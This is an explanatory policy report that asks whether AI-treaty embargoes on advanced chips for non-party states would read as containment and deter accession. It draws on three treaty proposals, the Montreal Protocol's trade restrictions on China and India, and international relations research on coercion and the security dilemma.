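# Would restricting AI trade with states outside a treaty look like containment and discourage them from joining?

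## What would an AI agreement deny to states outside it?

Researchers have proposed several international agreements under which states would limit or supervise the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). States that join such an agreement are parties, those that have not joined are non-parties, and joining is called accession. Some of the proposals contain a non-party restriction, which limits what parties may trade with non-parties. The restricted goods are mainly specialised computer chips and the machines that make them, and in some versions also the AI models that run on the chips.

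The United States has withheld such chips from China since October 2022 without any treaty, using export controls, which are national rules that ban exports of listed goods or require a licence for them. A treaty that kept the same chips from the same country could easily look like containment, a policy of holding back a rival's power whatever the rival does. Non-aligned states, which keep ties with both Washington and Beijing and resist choosing between them, might see it that way too. The restriction might then discourage states it was meant to bring in.

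### Why restrict trade with outsiders at all

The usual reason for restricting trade with states outside a treaty is free-riding. When some states hold back from a dangerous activity, only they give up its benefits, but everyone is safer. A state outside the treaty shares in that safety, and its firms can take the business that firms in member states gave up.

Suppose that a state loses *c* by complying and that its own restraint makes it safer by *d*. For most states *d* is small, because most of the danger comes from what others do. Staying out then leaves the state better off by *c* − *d*. If parties cut off trade worth *t* to an outsider and restore it on accession, the outsider is better off joining once *t* is larger than *c* − *d*. A side payment, meaning money, technology or access that a state receives for joining, also offsets *c* − *d*, but by rewarding states that join instead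 of penalizing those that stay out.

Trade restrictions also serve to stop leakage, the movement of an activity to places the rules don't cover. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) worries that a country could attract large AI projects by leaving them unregulated, becoming a "compute haven" similar to a tax haven. Parties that sell chips to such a country help undercut their own rules.

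The same embargo can be used to prevent leakage or to give outsiders a reason to join. It can succeed at the first even if no outsider ever joins, but it has failed at the second if it is still in force against the same states decades later. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, is the best-known precedent for restricting trade with non-parties.

### Why AI chips can be withheld

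Advanced AI chips have very few suppliers, so states under an embargo would have few other places to buy them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, an American designer, accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025. Nvidia does not manufacture its chips, and TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. In 2025 four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of that memory and of the world's advanced packaging capacity by value, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026 the credit insurer Atradius still described the industry as dependent on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

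Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or states control it that they can cut others off. Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear trade, where each of the dual-use goods under international supply rules has between 6 and 59.

Control over the supply of AI chips is incomplete, because China has a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips, and smugglers move others across borders. The location of the chokepoints matters as much as their number. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and classes the last four as American allies. A treaty's power to withhold chips would therefore come largely from the United States and its partners, whoever drafts it.

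### Three proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) first set out the idea in detail. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, judging each state's whole system of AI regulation against agreed minimum standards. The scheme does not cover military AI. GovAI's short summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, explains that a state could fail because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them.

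An uncertified state would lose trade in both directions. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, so a manufacturer could lose a foreign market because of an AI model in its product. Participating states could also stop exporting AI models, finished AI products, and AI inputs such as specialised chips.

The pattern comes partly from civil aviation, where a UN agency audits each state's safety oversight and national regulators act on the results. The US regulator can bar the airlines of a state that falls short. Trager and colleagues quote China's aviation law, which recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if they meet the UN agency's minimum standards. The Chinese government therefore already applies a similar rule to other countries, in a field where nobody regards it as containment.

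Any such scheme has a second free-rider problem, because each participant would rather keep selling to outsiders and let the others enforce the restrictions. Trager and colleagues would address this by certifying only states that enforce them. A state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to escape them, and it would then take political effort to stop enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch. If a key state left, the agreement might also revert to a weaker form in which states are only asked to enforce the restrictions, or it might collapse.

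According to one footnote, certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for access to AI supply-chain technology, since existing export restrictions seem to depend on additional factors. China could in principle meet every standard, receive its certificate and still be unable to buy the chips. That weakens the whole incentive to join, because *t* in the arithmetic above brings a state in only if joining ends the loss.

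Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", written in 2024 and posted online in July 2025, drops the ban on imports and concentrates on hardware. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Parties to the chips agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with the agency's own safeguards. The rule would not cover ordinary chips, and Belfield estimates that the restricted kind make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips. Stockpiling would not help an excluded state for long, because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years.

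The embargo would be the last of four stages, after a registry of chips, a chain-of-custody record backed by random audits, and security features built into the hardware. Belfield is not quite clear about which states it would cover. In some passages he would withhold chips from states that do not *comply* with the safeguards, and in others from states that do not *participate* in the agency. A government that met the standards but declined to join would be denied chips only under the second test.

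Of the three designs, this one is closest to existing American policy. It builds on the 2022 chip controls, which Belfield says were mainly meant to limit the ability of adversaries, "in particular China's", to buy or build high-end AI chips. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because the US and China are generally antagonistic, China objects to the controls and the West fears espionage.

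Belfield anticipates the charge of antagonism and calls it not completely fair, because the controls already cut China off, whereas the agreement would at least offer a way back for a state that could verify its assurances. That is a reasonable point, but a club of American allies would decide whether China had complied, so the value of the offer depends on whether Beijing would trust their verdict. Belfield also warns that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, could resent losing them, and that critics could attack the division between states that may hold the technology and states that may not, as they have with nuclear weapons.

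The third proposal is the most drastic, and it reverses China's place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times that many.

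Article I sets out the principle that only parties may own or operate AI chips, or chipmaking capacity, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-parties lose that access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

Articles V and VII place heavy conditions on the chips that parties keep. Article V gives each party 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip; sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025.) Article VII adds continuous on-site monitoring, possibly with hardware that would let the treaty's governing council switch chips off remotely. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the chips must stay off. Scher and colleagues nonetheless present Article VII as a reason to join, because states that accept supervision can keep using AI chips.

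The draft's export ban is in Article VI, although Article I refers to Articles V and VII. Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. It also forbids selling them other advanced chips, or the equipment to make those, unless the treaty's technical body authorises the sale. The draft defines "advanced" as 28 nanometres or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary smartphones, so a strict technical body could damage much more of a non-party's economy than its AI industry. By default, non-parties could still rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad, though Scher and colleagues note that parties could also cut off cloud rental and access to AI models.

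Article XII goes beyond trade. If there is credible evidence that any state, party or not, is working towards superintelligence, a party may take "Protective Actions": cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or, at the extreme, military strikes. These are a last resort. Except in emergencies, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. The acting state must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. These constraints are real, but the draft treats any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a non-party could become a target by exceeding a limit it never accepted.

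An Executive Council would run all this, with the United States and China as its only members at the start. It would decide by consensus. Each member could veto the technical body, and the two together could amend the treaty, while other parties could only recommend amendments. China would therefore help enforce the chip embargo. Scher and colleagues do not think an agreement could work with either country outside it, so under their design suspicion of containment would come mostly from third states, which would face an embargo directed jointly by the two great powers.

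A cautious government would also weigh the terms for leaving before it joined. A party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and either remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

No AI treaty restricts trade with states outside it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and noted that many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their draft is missing. Nobody can yet observe how China or any other state would respond to such a restriction, so the evidence has to be indirect. Ozone, chemical and nuclear agreements show how states reacted to treaty rules about other goods. The American chip controls show how states react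 to losing access to AI chips, but one country imposed those controls under its own law.

The worry about containment combines two claims. The first is that China or non-aligned states would see the restriction as containment. What governments say and write is evidence about this, but somewhat weak evidence, because a government may complain of containment to bargain for better terms.

The other claim is that seeing the restrictions as containment would keep states out of the treaty. This does not follow from the first claim. A government can denounce an embargo as hostile but join anyway because it needs the chips, or accept that the treaty is sincere but stay out because compliance costs too much. Only the record of which states joined, when and why can distinguish these cases.

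The earlier arithmetic shows what the second claim requires. Let *p* be the added drawback of joining that arises because the restriction looks like containment, such as the humiliation of yielding to a rival or the risk of depending on one. A state gains *d* − *c* by joining if there is no restriction, and *d* − *c* + *t* − *p* if there is one. The restriction therefore discourages accession only if *p* is greater than *t*, the value of the lost trade, so evidence of resentment alone does not establish the claim. The lost trade counts in full only for a state that believes it will come back after joining. If a state expects the embargo to continue regardless, *t* shrinks towards zero, and even mild resentment would be enough for the restriction to discourage accession.

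## How did China and India respond to the ozone trade restrictions?

China and India were outside the Montreal Protocol when its trade restrictions took effect on 1 January 1990. They had turned down the 1987 terms and joined after the parties improved them, China in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Their case can be used to check whether large countries outside a treaty saw its trade restrictions as containment, and whether the restrictions kept them from joining.

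The Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 the main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam and to clean electronics, while halons were used to put out fires. Industrial countries first agreed to halve their CFC use by 1998, and later agreed to stop nearly all of it by the end of 1995.

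### What Article 4 banned

The original Article 4 restricted imports from non-parties more than exports to them. Its text, reprinted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), required every party to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties by 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty entered into force. Only developing-country parties had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties, starting in 1993. The industrial countries, which were the main producers, could keep selling to them.

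The industrial countries faced an accounting rule instead. The Protocol limits each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party. Its consumption would count as 80 tonnes before 1993 and 100 afterwards, so each tonne sold outside the treaty used up allowance that its own industry needed. According to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, the rule was meant to make exporters press their customers to join. In June 1990 the London Amendment extended the export ban to all parties, also from 1 January 1993.

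A ban on the chemicals alone would have let non-parties keep selling refrigerators that contained them. Article 4 of the consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), therefore provides for a list of such products. The list took effect on 27 May 1992 and covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels and some ingredients for plastics. Parties then had a year to stop importing these goods from non-parties, unless they had objected to the list. Singapore objected to part of it until April 1993, according to the United Nations' official register of accessions, *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*.

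The most ambitious step would have extended the restrictions to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, a huge range from electronics cleaned with CFC solvents to flash-frozen food. The parties had until 1 January 1994 to decide whether such a ban was feasible. In 1993 an expert panel reported that traces of the chemicals would be very expensive to detect in some products and undetectable in others, and the parties dropped the idea. The OECD argues that the mere possibility of a ban had already signalled to exporters that an industry using CFCs could not survive outside the treaty.

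Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and to offer no new subsidies or credit for those exports. Technology for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing substitutes, was exempt. Article 4 thus withheld from non-parties what the parties were giving up themselves, but still allowed them access to substitutes, at least on paper.

### Complying without joining

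A state could escape the bans without joining the Protocol through a compliant non-party exemption. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, a meeting of the parties may lift the bans for a non-party that fully complies with the Protocol's limits and has submitted data to prove it.

In November 1992 the parties found Colombia in full compliance and exempted it from the trade restrictions. The exemption ran from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until the Protocol took effect in Colombia, which acceded in December 1993. The same meeting offered temporary relief from the export ban to any other non-party that declared its compliance and sent in data by 31 March 1993. Dominica, Grenada, Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru all acceded on that date. This may be a coincidence, or some of these governments may have been watching the deadline and found it simpler to join than to apply for relief.

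For a developing country, joining was probably simpler than qualifying for the exemption in paragraph 8. Article 5 lets developing countries postpone the cuts for ten years, but only if they are parties. Read literally, paragraph 8 held a developing non-party to the industrial countries' timetable. It also required an exempt state to comply with Article 4, so Colombia, which was exempt, had to refuse trade with the remaining outsiders and could not serve as a route for CFC sales between them and the parties.

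Large developing countries could therefore make little practical use of the exemption. Its value was in helping the parties answer the complaint that they were penalizing states for not joining, when the stated purpose was to stop pollution.

That answer could have helped in trade law too. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires members to treat each other's goods equally and generally forbids import and export bans. A GATT member outside the Protocol could have argued that Article 4 broke both rules, and the parties would have had to rely on GATT's general exceptions. The OECD left open how such a case would end. Nobody had brought one by 1997, but that is weak evidence that outsiders accepted the bans, because only 24 states were still outside by then. They had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

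### The refusal and the London bargain

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first because they were building CFC industries and did not want to pay for abandoning them. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Substitutes were also expensive. *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* (Talbot, 1992) compares a common refrigerant that cost $0.50 a pound in 1987 with a replacement projected to cost $3 a pound in 1994. Users would also need new equipment.

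Both governments also thought that the countries that caused the damage should pay to repair it. Industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 percent of its CFCs.

China and India had a strong bargaining position because they had more than a third of the world's population and their demand for refrigerators was growing fast. Talbot reports an estimate that world CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia signed the Protocol and used the allowance it gave them. If the developing countries outside the treaty consumed CFCs at the rate of rich countries, world use would triple.

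The 1987 text already included the ten-year delay for developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs and halons per person a year. China consumed 46,600 tonnes in 1986, or roughly 0.04 kilograms per person, so as a party it could have increased its consumption several times over before any cuts began.

The 1987 text had much weaker provisions on money. Parties undertook to "facilitate" subsidies, aid and credits for alternative technology, but they named no sum and created no fund. Talbot writes that the text contained no mention of financial assistance, which is slightly too strong.

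At a conference in London in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed an international fund. China argued that industrial countries should pay for all of it and supply the more expensive substitutes for free. India pressed hardest on technology because it feared depending on chemicals it could not make. After a long argument, the United States and the other industrial countries accepted the principle of a fund, and the parties adopted the London Amendment in June 1990.

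The amendment provided for a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of replacing the chemicals. The parties set an initial budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the accession of China and India, so a third of the money was for two states that had not yet joined. The budget rose to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

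Developing countries also gained power over the treaty. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee, where a decision needs two-thirds of both the developing and the industrial members. Under the 1987 rules, tightening the limits required support from parties that accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption, which favoured the heaviest users. The amendment replaced that requirement with separate majorities among developing and industrial parties.

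The amended Article 5 also states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that cannot comply because this aid has fallen short may notify the other parties, who must then meet and decide what to do. Until they meet, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against it. Few treaties give developing countries such a direct remedy if donors fail to pay.

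Developing countries got weaker terms for technology transfer than they wanted. They asked for "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the industrial countries promised "fair and most favourable conditions". Pfluger describes this promise as a requirement to transfer the best available substitutes, but in 1997 the OECD still called the terms a matter of debate.

The United Nations register shows that China acceded to the Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Pfluger writes that the fund prompted China to sign in June 1990 and that India signed a day later, but this cannot be right, because the Protocol was open for signature only until 15 September 1988 and neither country ever signed it. Talbot cites a *Financial Times* headline from 29 June 1990, the last day of the London meeting, that said Peking was "set to sign". Pfluger's date probably comes from an announcement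 of that kind. The correct dates matter for judging motives because they show that China joined about a year after the promise of money, and India about two years after.

### What each government saw in the treaty

Chinese officials said openly that growth came first. Before China joined the Montreal Protocol, a spokesman for its environmental agency acknowledged that a damaged ozone layer would hurt the Chinese most, since they were a fifth of humanity, but said "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on producing ozone-depleting chemicals.

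The London terms changed the incentives to join. Pfluger, drawing on research by Zhao and Ortolano, explains that some Chinese industries that used CFCs, such as refrigeration, earned substantial revenue abroad. Their future depended on access to new chemicals and to markets in treaty countries. China's weak, poorly funded environmental agency stood to gain staff training and authority from administering the fund's projects. Chinese scientists had been urging action since at least 1986, when the government sent observers to a UN working group on the ozone layer. China also stood to gain prestige, because it took a leading part in the negotiations over the fund and could present itself as a responsible power.

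India had almost none of these reasons to join. Two-thirds of its users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and the government did not know how to find them all, let alone convert them. Many of these businesses were barely profitable and expected a phase-out to bankrupt them. The environment ministry thought a phase-out would be costly and unpopular. Indian scientists preferred to work on local pollution and felt that the countries that had caused the ozone problem should solve it.

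Indian officials also worried about sovereignty. The first replacements for CFCs would themselves have to be phased out within a few decades, so a country that adopted them might depend on foreign manufacturers for the first set of substitutes and then for the next. India wanted the technology itself, but many of the firms that owned it refused to share it because of their intellectual property rights.

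Pfluger sums up this fear as "green imperialism", the use of environmental rules for economic or political gain, but none of the evidence for it is a statement by an Indian official. The definition comes from a 2005 book. The accompanying quotation is from the Indian activist Vandana Shiva, who wrote in 1993, after India had joined, that blame was shifting from manufacturers such as DuPont to millions of poor users. Indian concern about equity and dependence is better documented.

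The fund itself caused some of the resentment. According to research by Sims that Pfluger cites, taking money from rich countries was politically explosive and angered a small but vocal part of the Indian public that followed North-South relations. The London terms made the money easier to accept because they treated it as compensation for a problem that developing countries had not caused and gave those countries half the votes on how to spend it.

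### Why the complaint was not about containment

The ozone restrictions carried a stigma in India, where many people saw the treaty that contained them as rich countries' terms for the poor. But the accounts by the OECD, Pfluger and Talbot do not record the Chinese or Indian government describing the bans as an attempt to hold back a strategic rival. These are studies of environmental politics and law, so they may not cover what Chinese security officials thought in private. Still, if the charge had been prominent in the negotiations, at least one of them would probably mention it.

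One likely reason is that the parties were imposing much harsher limits on themselves. Between 1986 and 1994, the European Union cut its consumption of CFCs and halons by 88 percent, Japan cut its consumption by 85 percent, and American consumption fell to zero. Over the same years, China's consumption rose by 95 percent and India's by 193 percent, as the treaty allowed. A policy meant to weaken China would be unlikely to let Chinese industry nearly double its use of the chemicals while American industry gave them up.

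The restricted goods also mattered little to military power. Most of the trade was in coolants, propellants and solvents, and a country without CFCs could run the same refrigerators on another coolant. Armed forces did use halons to protect equipment from fire, and the phase-out made an exception for solid rocket motors.

Substitutes made the bans much less of a burden, because a state could give up the chemicals and still do what it had used them for. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be on the market within five years, given the right incentives. Some industries found cheaper methods once they looked, notably electronics firms that stopped cleaning circuit boards with CFCs. But the substitutes also made India afraid of foreign suppliers, since a few companies abroad owned the technology.

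The history of the CFC trade probably helped too. The same accounts mention no earlier American attempt to keep CFCs from China or India, and American companies were selling more than $500 million worth a year in 1987. Neither government had an old grievance about CFCs that Article 4 could revive. The United Nations Environment Programme, rather than the United States, sponsored the negotiations. By the London meeting, at least 27 developing countries, including Mexico, Egypt, Nigeria and Brazil, had joined and were also bound to apply the import ban.

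Finally, the parties agreed to pay before most of the restrictions took hold, as the sequence of dates shows.

| Date | Trade restrictions | Money and membership |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Parties stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties | |
| 29 June 1990 | | Parties adopt the London Amendment and agree to create a fund |
| 1 January 1991 | | An interim fund begins work |
| 14 June 1991 | | China accedes |
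| 27 February 1992 | | South Korea accedes |
| 27 May 1992 | The list of products containing the chemicals takes effect | |
| 19 June 1992 | | India accedes |
| 1 January 1993 | Parties stop exporting CFCs and halons to non-parties | The permanent fund replaces the interim one |
| 27 May 1993 | Deadline for banning imports of the listed products | |

Neither China nor India ever faced the full set of restrictions. Until they joined, parties to the treaty could not buy CFCs from them, but could still sell them CFCs and import their refrigerators. When they were deciding whether to join, the threatened further restrictions were still a year or more away for China and about six months away for India, and both governments had already been offered money. How they would have reacted to an embargo already in force is unknown.

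All these features came together in a single treaty, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. But UN sponsorship, the industrial countries' commitments and the ten-year delay were already present in 1987, when China and India refused to join, so they were not enough to bring either country in. Those three features may help to explain why the two countries objected on grounds of fairness rather than rivalry. The money, the technology clause, the voting rules and the wider export ban came later.

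### The bans or the money

Most accounts agree that the fund and the trade restrictions both mattered, but differ on how much each did. Pfluger calls the side payments the dominant factor for both countries and the threat of sanctions a supporting one. He relies partly on Sell's work on bargaining between rich and poor countries, which attributes China's decision to the fund. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Pfluger also cites, gives more weight to the combination. Barrett argues that payments work only where states' interests differ sharply enough, and probably only alongside an effective penalty such as a trade ban.

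Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed how far the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole frightened industrial countries into acting. That helps explain why they were willing to pay at all.

Barrett's point fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a state that joins under a trade restriction gains *d* − *c* + *t* − *p*, plus any side payment, *m*. The parties designed the fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, so *m* roughly cancelled the cost of complying, *c*, and left *d* + *t* − *p*. Even a fairly small amount of threatened trade, *t*, could then outweigh the resentment, *p*. Without the fund, the same bans might have failed, as they had when China and India refused the 1987 terms.

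In China, funding and trade restrictions seem to have influenced different industries. Zhao and Ortolano found that funding was decisive for sectors such as foam, which sold mainly at home and had no foreign customers demanding a change. Refrigerator exporters had a reason to switch even without a grant, because they sold to countries in the treaty. China's decision to join affected both kinds of industry, so attributing it to only one of the incentives would be misleading.

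The case for the bans is weaker in India. Pfluger lists avoiding sanctions among India's main reasons for joining, but he also notes, in comparing the two countries, that Indian users of the chemicals had little export trade, so they had less to lose from closed markets than Chinese manufacturers did. India joined six months before the export ban, which is consistent with the threat having had some influence, but equally consistent with a slow government that had accepted the London terms in principle and needed two years to act on them. Either way, any resentment the bans caused did not keep India out once the parties had agreed to pay.

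South Korea is the best evidence that trade restrictions could persuade a state to join largely by themselves. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of conversion far above what the fund was likely to provide. But South Korea also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in February 1992, before the product list took effect and over a year before the parties dropped the plan to ban goods made with CFCs. The OECD names other reasons for joining too, including help with new technology and the ten-year delay, but South Korea's exports faced an unusually large threat.

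The OECD thinks the fund brought in China and India, and that the bans then made joining sensible for almost everyone else, because each new party shrank the market left outside. As evidence, it says that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting. But the United Nations register shows that at least 27 of the countries that the parties classed as developing in 1989 had joined by the time the meeting opened, when there was still no fund. About a dozen more joined in the next eighteen months, so the promise of money did not set off an immediate rush. Nearly 40 joined in the eighteen months after that, from January 1992 to June 1993, as the export ban approached and then took effect.

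For a small country that imported all its CFCs, the export ban meant losing the coolant for its existing refrigerators, while the ten-year delay meant that joining required almost nothing at first. The late surge therefore looks like a response to the bans. But the fund was also fully running by then, and the London Amendment came into force in August 1992, so the dates alone don't show how much of the surge was due to the bans and how much to the fund.

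## How does a state tell treaty enforcement from containment?

In the ozone case, China and India could see that the countries restricting trade were giving up the same chemicals themselves. A government facing an AI chip embargo would want similar evidence, because it cannot observe other governments' motives. Above all, it would want to know whether sales would resume if it joined. States enforcing a treaty have good reason to resume sales to a country that accepts the rules, but states containing a rival have little reason to, because the rival would still be powerful after it complied.

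Until a country joins the treaty, an embargo meant to enforce the treaty looks the same as one meant to contain the country. International relations scholars have studied this problem mainly in connection with sanctions, arms races and military threats. Their work suggests that a country can reasonably be suspicious of a treaty even when it isn't a cover for containment.

### Power over supply networks

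A few governments can cut others off from important goods and services because of how businesses built the world economy. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe the world economy as networks in which firms prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections. Over time, most traffic comes to pass through a few hubs, mainly in rich countries and above all in the United States. Companies built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to coerce other states, a practice Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence.

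A government can exploit a network hub in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or stop others from using it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. On the internet, the United States could collect data from American companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other countries. A state therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub, and export controls provide them for chips.

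An AI treaty could combine both kinds of power. Belfield's chip registry and the MIRI draft's on-site monitoring would show inspectors where the chips were and some of what they were doing. Inspectors would need this information to verify the treaty, but a government that feared the United States might expect the Americans to also use it to plan a tighter embargo or an attack.

Governments that fear this kind of pressure try to make themselves less vulnerable. Farrell and Newman write that the US decision in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers appears to have prompted a major rethink in Beijing of China's dependence on foreign chips. If China makes more of its own chips, the trade it would recover by joining a treaty (*t* in the earlier arithmetic) is worth less. An embargo can therefore become a weaker incentive to join the longer it lasts, even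 if it still slows China down.

Farrell and Newman do not predict how far this will go. States have a lot to lose by leaving an established network, and they stay as long as they gain more than they lose by being in it. Farrell and Newman think American power over networks would weaken faster if allies turned against it, because European allies control some of the hubs or could build alternatives. Their detailed evidence is about banking and the internet, but the point seems at least as strong for chips, since an embargo would depend on Dutch and Taiwanese companies.

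### Protective measures that look aggressive

Even a government with no hostile aims can alarm others, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem, known as the security dilemma. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) illustrates the consequences with a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, and they would all rather have the stag than a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit has reason to chase one too. Similarly, two governments that both wanted a safe AI agreement could fail to reach one if each feared that the other would race ahead while it held back.

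Officials who are sure of their good intentions often overlook this fear. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and suggested that any nation that felt threatened should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, a Soviet objection would only prove Soviet guilt. The sponsors of an AI treaty could easily make the same mistake and assume that only a state planning to build dangerous AI would object to the embargo.

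The dilemma nearly disappears when states can protect themselves by means that are useless for attack. A border fortress reassures neighbours more than a tank division does, although it can still shelter troops preparing to advance. A chip embargo is much more ambiguous, because the chips that a dangerous AI project would need are also useful to a country's armed forces and ordinary businesses. A ban on them therefore holds back a rival as well as reducing the danger.

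The further an embargo extends beyond what safety seems to require, the harder it is to explain as enforcement. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans insisted on 60 percent. A Japanese spokesman said the larger American advantage would make an attack on Japan possible, so people in Japan would suspect the Americans of wanting to keep that option. American naval officers privately shared the Japanese view of the military balance. A government outside the treaty could similarly suspect containment in the MIRI draft's default ban on selling non-parties any chip as advanced as an ordinary smartphone processor.

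Jervis suggests two ways to reduce the mistrust. Inspections give each side warning if the other starts to cheat. Breaking a large bargain into small steps limits how much either side can lose before it discovers the cheating. Neither can guarantee what a future government will want, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

A state can also be too understanding of another. In the 1930s, British leaders who wanted to avoid another needless war treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser contrasts "greedy" states, which the standard advice is to deter, with insecure ones, for which the right policy is less obvious. The sponsors of a treaty would have to decide which kind of state they were facing, while that state would be trying to decide the same about them. Jervis warns that if the sponsors guess wrong and use pressure, the other side may refuse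 to cooperate and become convinced that they are aggressive.

### Whether joining would end the pressure

A threat works only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed in 1966 that the threat "One more step and I shoot" depends on an unspoken promise, "And if you stop I won't." Scholars call this promise an assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so. A very strong state has the means to carry out its threat, but also to make new demands later.

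Cebul and colleagues tested this in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. The researchers told some respondents that China had military superiority in the region and others that the United States did. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam about other islands or had later pressed for more.

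Respondents rated how much they believed the threat and the assurance on scales from 0 to 4. Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point without lowering belief in the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. Superiority also reduced resistance overall, because it raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the assurance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a powerful state defeats its own purpose by applying pressure.

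Cebul and colleagues suggest that the balance could change when the target already believes the threat. More power would then add little to the threat's credibility but could still damage the assurance. China may well be in this position with chips, because the United States has withheld them since 2022 and Beijing has no reason to think the threat is a bluff. However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about China, because its respondents were ordinary Americans imagining Chinese pressure, while the treaty question is how Chinese officials would respond to American pressure.

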